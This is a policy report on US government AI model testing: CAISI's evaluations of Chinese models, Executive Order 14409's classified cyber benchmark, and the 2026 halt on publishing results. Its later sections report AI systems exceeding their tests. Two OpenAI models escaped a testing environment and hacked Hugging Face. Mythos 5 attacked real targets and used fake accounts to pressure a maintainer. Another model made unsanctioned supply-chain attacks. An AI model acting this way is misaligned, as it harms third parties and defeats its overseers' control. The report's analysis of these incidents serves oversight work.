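The center anticipated some of these objections in its report. It said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than selecting them according to the results. It gave the models equal budgets on each agent test, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set up the model properly. These precautions rule out some kinds of cherry-picking and error, but they don't establish whether nine benchmarks, with these weights, summarize a model's abilities well.

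### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The center published two more evaluations of Chinese models in July 2026, after the administration told it to pause its reports. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the center completed the first evaluation on 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July.

NIST's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. It was more secure than earlier Chinese models. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks in the test succeeded against it, although American closed models held out longer against attacks that the center developed for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests,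 but none of ten longer tasks that involved developing an attack. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

The second report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was published on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model. It describes joint tests by CAISI and UK AISI and covers only hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would probably be harder to attack. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not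 stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

### Whether the gap with American models grew

The center's reports show no clear trend in the gap between Chinese and American models. On all four benchmarks that appeared in both the 2025 results and the V4 Pro report, V4 Pro was closer to the best American model than DeepSeek V3.1 had been. The gap fell from 14 points to three on OTIS-AIME and from 12 to seven on SWE-bench Verified. But Kimi K2 Thinking had already been about three points behind on GPQA, where V4 Pro trailed by six, and slightly ahead on SMT 2025, where V4 Pro trailed by three. Scores near 100% also leave little room for a gap. On the harder hacking test that the center introduced for V4 Pro, the gap was 39 points, larger than on either of the old hacking tests.

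The gap seems to have narrowed slightly, from eight months for V4 Pro in April to six for GLM-5.2 in June. The evidence is weak because the two models had nearly the same scores on most tests, and the July report left out ARC-AGI-2, one of the three benchmarks that had hurt V4 Pro most. That change could account for some of the apparent progress.

Outside estimates are mostly a little lower than the center's eight months. The research organization Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into its own index, found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It put the average gap between the best open-weight and the best closed models at four months since January 2026. DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in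 the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the gap felt larger than that.

A steady lag in months can still mean a growing difference in ability if the newest models improve faster than earlier ones did. Brand and Lambert read the center's May chart as showing a widening gap, but described the gap in Epoch's index as roughly stable.

### What the public learned about American models

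In late 2024 the center and its British counterpart published detailed reports on their joint pre-deployment tests of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Between the center's renaming in June 2025 and the halt, every full evaluation it published was mainly about Chinese models: DeepSeek's in September, Kimi K2 Thinking in December and V4 Pro in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

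The imbalance exists partly because the AI Action Plan ordered the center to publish its work on Chinese models. Another reason is that a damaging report could make American companies less willing to share their unreleased models. The center's findings on those models mostly stayed with the developers, who could choose what to include in their own documents, as OpenAI did with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

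Readers therefore learned about American models mainly from reports on Chinese ones. The DeepSeek and Kimi evaluations, for example, show that GPT-5 was far better than Opus 4 at hacking puzzles. The appendix to the July assessment of GLM-5.2 gives capability scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the center had tested with some safeguards disabled. On the test of developing attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. The report also compares GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of other American models, but it has no results for Mythos Preview's safeguards.

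## Executive Order 14409 and the classified tests

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the federal government a second way to test AI models before their release. Unlike the center's agreements, the order covers only a model's hacking abilities, and the tests are classified. He assigned the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that defends civilian government networks. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) never mentions the center.

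### The dispute before the order

The immediate reason for the order was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model the company kept from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) called the model a "major catalyst" for the White House discussions. Officials had been working on at least one related plan before Mythos appeared, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Under that plan, the Pentagon would have led safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments.

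In May the Washington Post reported that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test the models, and Nextgov/FCW saw signs that the administration wanted the intelligence agencies to lead. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a "knife fight" involving the spy agencies, Commerce and a pro-industry group. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking, but he thought Commerce should take part too.

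The center removed the announcement of its May agreements from its website because of this dispute. It was told to do so while the White House was working out the order, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), which cites a person familiar with the matter.

### How section 3 works

Section 3 of the order gave the three agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The order contains no score or example from which a developer could work out the threshold, and outsiders can't look it up because the process is classified.

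Trump gave the NSA director the final say, but it isn't entirely clear over what. The order first tells the agencies to "determine the threshold" and then assigns "such a determination" to the director, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other Pentagon officials. Read literally, the order has the NSA director set the threshold. The more common interpretation, given in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government, is that the director decides which models are covered.

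The director may well both set the standard and apply it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert could then catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centers already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers.

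The NSA also has its own interest in the models. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (Defense One, 2026), which relays a New York Times report, says the agency was already using versions of Mythos experimentally in August. It used the model to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The NSA therefore judges how dangerous a model's hacking skills are while also being a potential user of those skills. This gives it plenty of relevant expertise, but also a reason to keep some of its findings secret.

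The agencies are supposed to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order leaves open who decides when to share them. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) read it as leaving that decision to the NSA director. That may be how it works in practice, but the text doesn't clearly support this reading, because the order's phrase "such a determination" refers more naturally to the threshold than to the sharing. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers might never learn the results for their own models.

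The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of critical infrastructure companies, which would get the model early to strengthen their defenses.

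The 30-day period ends when the first trusted partners get the model. This may be much earlier than the public release, which news reports often give as the end of the period. If a developer wants to give a model to several banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

### Voluntary access, involuntary label

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 to make a developer wait for approval. But the clause applies only to section 3 and doesn't limit agencies' powers under other laws, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models later that month.

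Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, argued that only part of the arrangement is voluntary. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post that Breaking Defense quoted. This is a fair reading of the text, although the order attaches no penalty or duty to the label, so any pressure would have to come from elsewhere. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the government could favor cooperative companies when it awards contracts or research money. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

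### The role of Commerce and the center

The order requires the three agencies to consult the secretary of commerce, "through" the director of NIST, when they design the tests and the framework. It doesn't give Commerce a veto, and Commerce isn't among those the NSA director must consult on the final determination. The table shows how the work is divided on paper. The last column is based largely on Horizon's guide.

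| Body | Role under section 3 | Related work |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Helps build the tests and framework | Leads a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws |
| NSA | Helps build the tests and framework; its director makes the determination | Works with AI companies on security, including joint attacks on their systems |
| CISA | Helps build the tests and framework; consulted on the determination | Directs the defense of civilian federal networks |
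| National Cyber Director and science adviser | Consulted on the tests, framework and determination | Coordinate policy from the White House |
| Commerce, through NIST | Consulted on the tests and framework | Houses the center |
| The center | None stated | Tests models under its own agreements, including for biological and chemical risks |

The NSA is probably stronger in this group than the table suggests. The Treasury had little to do with AI policy before Mythos, and Horizon found little public information about which Treasury offices would do the work. CISA had lost about a third of its staff. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, it had also lacked a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. The order lists the Treasury first, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026)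 describes the NSA as leading the group.

Under the order, NIST's director could ask the center's staff for help with the tests but doesn't have to. The text doesn't make clear whether a developer that already shares its models with the center can count this toward the 30 days or has to hand the model over twice. The order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service noted that it was unclear which organizations should do technical work such as developing the benchmarks.

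The omission surprised people who knew the center's work. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne and a former Obama administration lawyer, told Axios that the center's absence was "hard to ignore" and that people would ask whether the administration was reducing its role or redefining it. The Commerce Department declined to answer Axios' questions about this. White House spokesperson Liz Huston said only that the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

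Three days after the order, Trump signed a companion directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It doesn't mention Commerce. It tells the NSA's AI Security Center to form partnerships, which may include joint red-teaming, with willing companies. This overlaps with what Commerce's testing center does under its own agreements.

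### Changes from the May draft

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly warned him the night before that a government review could slow companies down and that a voluntary system might later become mandatory. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the earlier draft.

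The draft and the signed order are nearly identical. The main change is that the signed order allows the government up to 30 days of access, down from 90 in the draft. Some industry officials had wanted only 14, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the signed order a "minor win" for the industry, but thought Sacks had lost the larger argument because Trump signed "practically the same document." The shorter period leaves less time for slow work by experts and for fixing whatever they find.

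The other notable change is that the signed order requires the agencies to consult the secretary of commerce through the director of NIST, while the draft required them to consult the director. The draft already involved the Commerce Department, since NIST is part of it, but the new wording brought in Lutnick personally. That may have given the department more influence, but it also made it harder for NIST to present its own views. Neither version named the center, so its absence can't be a result of the lobbying that followed the canceled ceremony.

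### The framework since August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had met the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called the document a draft and was not sure it was final.

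Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people whom officials briefed that day. According to their accounts in Axios's *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and "national security risks", but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30 days, only some employees would have access to the model, which would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Various officials would take part in the review, so no single office would be in charge.

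Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing such models makes the results more relevant, but testers would find any serious problem just before the planned launch.

The framework currently exempts open-weight models such as Kimi K3, the kind the center has written about most. Sources told *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) that the administration might add them later. The administration has its own reasons for exempting open models, including that Cairncross wants American ones adopted around the world (Nextgov/FCW, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026).

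Both left and right criticized the decision to keep the framework secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". This distinction seems right, since there are good reasons to keep test questions private, but it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which agency receives a model or how a company can appeal.

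Five Democratic senators asked about some of these points in a letter of 3 August, including which agencies would decide and whether independent experts would take part. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a public records request for the framework. On 3 September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of the framework from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. The White House had not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner listed the open questions.

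The center's role is still unclear. Hammond, arguing that the framework was a public record, listed NIST among the agencies that would implement it. Campus Technology reported on 12 August that the White House was still deciding the roles of NIST and CISA. The administration has not since announced a role for the center.

The NSA has been more open about its plans. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and that many conversations with developers were under way. He didn't say whether any developer had provided an unreleased model. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the program was fully operating.

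The framework could also affect the center's work with other countries. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. If they can't, UK AISI might have to wait longer for some American models, and the two institutes would find it harder to test them together before release, as they did in 2024.

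### Whether the order moved testing away from the center

A common account is that the order moved the evaluation of AI models from the center to the security agencies. In June, Horizon cited "recent reporting and speculation" that some of the work might be shifting. The timing makes this plausible, because a week after Trump signed the order, reports appeared that the administration had told the center to stop publishing its findings.

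Executive Order 14409 doesn't cancel the center's agreements, transfer its staff or forbid it to test models for cyber risks. The classified process was new, so strictly speaking the order didn't take it away from the center. A secret benchmark run by the NSA could in principle exist alongside the center's unclassified evaluations, and Budd asked the administration to let the two organizations work together.

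The center had a reasonable claim to run the classified tests. It already had agreements with the leading developers, had tested their models for hacking abilities, and had just arranged to work in classified settings. OpenAI and others in the industry publicly argued for keeping evaluations there, or at least in a civilian agency. Trump instead gave other agencies what may become the most important government test of a new model, and developers with little time before a launch may come to treat the center's tests as optional.

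It is less clear what has happened in practice. The government was already reviewing models before the framework existed. According to Forlini, it worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave it early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber. Forlini doesn't say which agencies did the work. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror these existing reviews. The center lost the lead on classified cyber tests under the order, but according to Transformer's sources it was still testing frontier models in July, so it may have been involved in these reviews.

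### Biology, chemistry and loss of control

Whether a model is covered depends only on its cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The framework's phrase "national security risks" might include biological and chemical weapons, but the order provides no test for them.

This work, including the DualChem partnership with Scale, therefore stays with the center by default, but the center may not keep it. In mid-2025 Kratsios named the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as places that could evaluate AI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Horizon thinks the Energy Department's national laboratories could plausibly take on more of this testing because they have scientists in all these fields and facilities for classified work.

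It is unclear which tests, if any, cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Section 3 doesn't mention it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the June memorandum requires that AI systems adopted by the national security agencies be "steerable, and controllable". This protects the government as a customer but doesn't require anyone to test a model before its public release.

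In July two OpenAI models escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, which counted 17,600 hacking actions in five days, according to Mitchell. The cyber tests could show whether a model has the skills for such an attack, but not whether it might use them without being asked. That requires a different kind of test, in which the model is free to misbehave and the testers watch what it does.

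## The June 2026 directive to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's summary of the article names only one of those officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. He heads a White House office and is outside the center's formal chain of command, which runs through the Commerce Department.

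No written version of the instruction seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell exactly which reports the officials meant, whether they allowed exceptions, or what would end the pause. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the instruction in a letter to the White House later that month, but he had only the Journal's article to cite as evidence. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the story, and gave the Journal a general statement about the many agencies that contribute to Trump's AI agenda. Transformer and the AP later treated the halt as a fact, but neither cited a document or a named witness.

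### The reported reasons

Gizmodo's summary contains two possible reasons for the pause. It was supposed to last while the administration implemented the order, and it came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

These reasons differ on when the pause should end. If officials wanted the center to stop publishing only while three agencies designed the classified tests, it should have been free to publish again around August, when the White House said the framework was finished. If they thought the results were dangerous, finishing the framework would be no reason to lift the pause. The first reason also can't explain the whole pause, because the order deals only with hacking, and putting it into effect doesn't require withholding results about biology or chemistry. The second is weaker as evidence because it describes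 the mood at the time, not necessarily what officials told the center.

Rivalry between offices may also have played a part. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials told the paper that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. This circumstantial evidence suggests that Cairncross was silencing a competitor, though he may well have been worried about security too.

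### The web page removed in May

The administration had already withdrawn some of the center's public information a month earlier. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced the center's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the announcement page was gone by the afternoon of 11 May. The link first led to an error message and later to the center's general website. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to Rozen's questions. Axios later reported that the center had been told to take the page down while the White House was working out the order.

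The NIST page described the agreements in general terms and gave the total of more than 40 completed evaluations, but it contained no test results. It quoted Chris Fall, then the center's director, as saying that the agreements "help us scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment."

Removing the announcement concealed very little, since news organizations had already reported the agreements. Microsoft also published its own account, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which said such work would help "build public trust and confidence in advanced AI systems". The public mainly lost the government's own statement of what it had agreed to do. The announcement was missing from NIST's list of the center's news on 4 June, before the Journal's report, and from the agency's list of AI news in early December.

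Nothing suggests that the agreements ended. But the episode makes it harder to explain the June directive by security alone, because officials had already restricted what the center could tell the public in a case where the information would not have helped an attacker.

### Which publications stopped

Accounts differ on how much the directive covered. Gizmodo and Transformer describe a stop to reports on models, and Budd's letter refers to findings from "testing and evaluating frontier AI models". The AP story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), opens with the broader claim that the center "has stopped publishing its research", but later in the story Burke refers only to reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing. Gold's August report for CNN describes the broadest order, to stop communicating with the public at all.

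The center's publications after 9 June fit the narrower accounts better:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Evaluation of a Chinese model |
| 23 July, updated 12 August | Assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities, with UK AISI | Evaluation of a Chinese model |
| October | Key practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation | Guidance |
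| 24 November | Draft practices for measuring uplift | Guidance, open for comment |

The October guidance is particularly hard to reconcile with a general ban. The center issued it jointly with the NSA and CISA (NSA, 2026), two of the three agencies that Trump had put in charge of the classified tests. If the administration had wanted to keep the center out of public view, it would hardly have put the center's name on joint advice to industry. The guidance also came out before the AP story, so any complete ban on communication, if there ever was one, had ended by the time the story appeared.

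NIST as a whole kept publishing on AI. On 2 November, six days before the AP story, it announced a report on a May workshop about AI incidents, which more than 400 people had attended. But NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) came from the agency's cybersecurity and privacy program, so it is not evidence of what the center was allowed to publish.

The two July evaluations are harder to explain, because they are the kind of report the directive was supposed to stop. The officials may have intended the directive to cover only American models. They may have intended it to cover all models but made exceptions for Chinese ones, which the AI Action Plan directs the center to evaluate publicly. Or they may have relaxed the pause after five weeks without announcing it.

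If the directive applied only to American models, it stopped very little of what the center had recently been publishing, since its full evaluations were mainly of Chinese models. The directive would then have been mostly a precaution, to keep the center from starting to publish what it was learning from Google, xAI and the others under their new agreements.

The July reports give mixed evidence for this reading. In the text of the Kimi K3 report, the center and UK AISI name the Chinese models but give only group averages for the leading American ones. They also do not name the four publicly released closed models that had completed the simulated attack on a company network, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. These omissions look deliberate. But six days earlier, the center had published scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, by name, in its report on GLM-5.2. If officials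 had banned the center from publishing results on American models, they did not enforce the ban consistently.

It is also unclear how much the lack of published evaluations since July means. The center has never published model evaluations on a regular schedule. Its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 came 140 days apart, when it was under no order to stop. When the AP story appeared, 108 days had passed since the Kimi K3 report, and by 5 December it had been 135 days. NIST's list of AI news shows no later evaluation of a named model, but the list is incomplete, since it omits the GLM-5.2 assessment. Without the Journal's report, an outsider could have taken the gap since July for an ordinary one.

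Nobody has announced that the pause is over or that it is permanent. The Journal called it a "pause" and tied it to the order. But Trump told the agencies to "develop and maintain" the classified tests, and maintaining them has no end date, so the pause could go on indefinitely if it lasts as long as the work on the order.

### Reasons to keep results secret

The administration has not publicly made a detailed case for the pause, but the arguments for secrecy are fairly easy to infer, and some are good.

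One reason to stop publishing is that test results can help attackers. Criminals can use scores to choose which model to download, and foreign spy agencies can use them to choose which one to steal, though scores don't teach anyone to hack. The danger is greater if a report includes the wording that got past a model's safeguards, or describes a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed.

The center and UK AISI still published a report on Kimi K3 on NIST's website on 23 July. They found that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it initial access. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July, so the report would have been useful to criminals looking for a free hacking tool as well as to companies deciding how urgently to repair their networks. If fear of helping attackers had determined what the center could publish,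 this report would have been an obvious one to hold back.

Reports on American models pose a different problem, because the government keeps secret the threshold at which a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". If the center published hacking scores for every new American model, and the public learned which models the NSA director had designated, readers could estimate the threshold by comparing the two. A developer could then train or present a model so that it fell just below the threshold. This is a reasonable argument for withholding some scores, but it doesn't apply to results on chemistry or on how easily an outsider can hijack an agent.

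Developers may also share less with the center if they expect it to publish what it finds. Their cooperation is voluntary, so they could end it. A company might tolerate a private list of its flaws but not a public ranking that places it last.

Past experience gives this argument only limited support. Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with the center after it published detailed joint tests of their models in late 2024, and OpenAI publicly called for a stronger center in the week before the Journal's report. OpenAI's call was not a request for more publicity, and companies may support a testing body partly because it is discreet. Still, the leading developers were not obviously trying to stop working with the center because of its publications. The argument does not apply to open Chinese models, which the center can download without anyone's permission.

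Foreign competitors can read the reports too. The Kimi K3 report showed Moonshot's engineers that their model was weak at developing attacks, but that result came from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that Moonshot could have run itself. Competitors learn more from results on private tests, and most from results on American models they can't yet use. Most outsiders couldn't use Mythos Preview, for example.

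Secrecy is therefore easiest to defend for information about unreleased American models, particularly their hacking abilities and any unfixed flaws. It is much harder to defend for reports on open Chinese models.

### What publication is good for

When developers release a model, they choose which tests to include and how to run them. The center can put competing models through the same tests with the same budget, which gives buyers and researchers a common baseline. One of those buyers is the federal government, and in early 2026 the center agreed to help the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, evaluate AI models before agencies acquire them. Secrecy needn't harm this work, because agencies can pass results to each other, but a hospital or a small software company has no such channel.

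Private testing organizations can fill part of the gap, and they too can compare models on equal terms. But they usually test the version that customers get, so they can't easily find out what an American closed model could do without its safeguards. They also have no access to secret information about weapons.

Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Brand and Lambert could question the weights behind the DeepSeek V4 Pro score only because the center had explained its calculation. Outside researchers also commented on the center's draft guide to benchmark tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings from the researchers' own work on whether AI agents perform reliably.

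The government could replace some of this with internal review, such as by specialists with security clearances. These reviewers would know things that academic critics don't, but there would be fewer of them, and they might hesitate to embarrass their own agency. The center has continued to ask for comments on its methods, so outsiders can still tell it how uplift should be measured, but they can't see whether it follows its own advice when it tests an important new model. The center's own guide to benchmark tests, which NIST released as a draft, treats transparency and reproducibility as aims of good evaluation. A secret report is neither transparent nor reproducible for anyone without access to it.

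Warnings about foreign models are the least controversial benefit of publishing, at least in Washington. Few companies have the staff to find out for themselves that an agent built on a particular Chinese model is easy to hijack, and an agency can hardly warn them in a classified document. The Kimi K3 report appeared a week after the model's release, early enough to influence companies that were still deciding whether to use it. The center acknowledged that this speed limited the assessment, which it called preliminary. It said its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability was unusually uncertain because it came from a single benchmark.

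The effect on public trust is harder to measure. When a government tests a product and doesn't publish the results, the public has to trust that the testers were competent and that nobody softened the findings. Critics in the AP story feared this. Regular publication would make it harder to soften findings unnoticed, because developers, former staff and foreign institutes could compare a report with what they knew.

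Publication builds this kind of trust only if it includes inconvenient results. UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during one of its cyber tests. The disclosure embarrassed the institute, which makes its other reports more believable. A center that published only its findings on Chinese models would give useful warnings, but readers would learn little about how candid it was when its findings could hurt an American company.

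### Delay, redaction and summaries

The government has options between publishing full reports and nothing at all. The center has already used several of them, though perhaps not as a deliberate policy.

Delaying publication works well for flaws that a developer can fix. Security researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw in private and describe it in public later, as the center did with the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent. Delay works less well for general abilities, which a developer can't repair in the same way. A long delay also makes a report much less useful to buyers, because new models replace old ones within months.

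Redaction would let the center publish conclusions without the questions, prompts or attack methods behind them. The center could also hide names, as it did in the Kimi K3 report by averaging the American results. Those averages show that Kimi K3 was behind the leading American models, but they don't help a customer find out which American model is safest.

Summaries reveal even less, but they are easy to slant. Lutnick claimed that DeepSeek trailed "far behind," and readers could check this only because the center had published the scores for each test.

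Better methods could eventually reduce the conflict. In March 2026 the center signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to work on evaluations. NIST wrote that the approach should meet the requirements of developers and data owners as well as the "scientific rigor demanded by researchers and evaluators". If the project succeeds, a company might be able to let outsiders verify a result without giving them the model or the data. But it is research, and could not have replaced the center's reports by June.

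A much simpler compromise would be to publish a list of the models the center has tested, with the date and general subject of each test. This would give attackers almost no help and let the public see that the work was continuing. The count of more than 40 evaluations was a rough version of such a list, but in May the department removed the page it appeared on.

### Senator Budd's letter

Budd's letter is the most developed public argument against the halt from the president's party. Budd signed it on 26 June and released it on 30 June. He addressed it to Cairncross, who had reportedly helped give the instruction, and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He sent copies to Bessent, Lutnick, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, White House chief of staff Susan Wiles and NSA director Joshua Rudd. The recipients lead nearly every part of the government involved in the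 dispute.

Budd notes that reports of the halt came soon after the executive order. He argues that American AI benefits from competition among researchers and testing organizations. Leading companies already work with such groups to look for weaknesses in their models, and open findings help later researchers. In his view, the center supports this field and has become a trusted resource for the companies.

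Budd also argues that the center has shown publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones, citing the May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. He adds that its work on DeepSeek's security flaws helps businesses avoid unsafe products, citing the September 2025 report.

Budd does support the administration's efforts to protect critical infrastructure, and he calls the NSA's expertise "critical". He thinks the government can't ignore dangers such as the theft of American technology, malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, and foreign states tampering with training data. He concludes that the NSA and the center should work together so that companies benefit from both.

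Senator Ted Budd ends his letter by asking the administration to let the center continue its work alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published." That qualification lets the administration decide what is possible and leaves plenty of room for redaction and delay. The title of his office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), sounds firmer than the letter itself.

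Budd bases his case on competitiveness and doesn't argue that Americans have a right to know about dangers in American models. This was probably the best way to persuade this White House, but it means that reports on Chinese models alone would meet much of his concern. He doesn't ask who ordered the halt, request a copy of the instruction, or set a deadline for an answer.

The center published two such reports within four weeks of the letter's release. Budd may have helped bring this about, but there is no direct evidence of it. The center finished its evaluation of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, so that work may have begun before he wrote, and Moonshot didn't release Kimi K3 until 16 July. Neither Cairncross nor Kratsios seems to have answered the letter publicly. In August, members of Congress were still asking why the reports had stopped.

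## What the public can still learn about model safety

The public can still learn about model safety from the center's British counterpart, developers, private evaluators, and the disclosures that some states now require. The center had published little about American models even before June 2026, so the public mainly lost the prospect of regular comparisons by a government tester with early access to those models.

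### UK AISI

UK AISI, a government body with far more money and staff than the center, is the closest substitute. Developers give it models before release, and it publishes often. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists 18 posts between 18 June and 26 October 2026, roughly the first four and a half months of the center's halt.

Some of these posts cover the same ground as the center's reports. In July the institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Other posts are about American models, which the center has not fully evaluated in public since 2024. On 28 September the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. (In a supply-chain attack, the attacker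 plants malicious code in software that other people will install.)

Two of UK AISI's publications from the autumn are particularly informative. The first, *Incident Report*, describes an accident in the institute's own tests. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute had been testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting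 it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

The institute then replayed the situation in simulations to find out why this happened. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often concluded in its written reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But a simple misunderstanding can't explain all of the attacks, because Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

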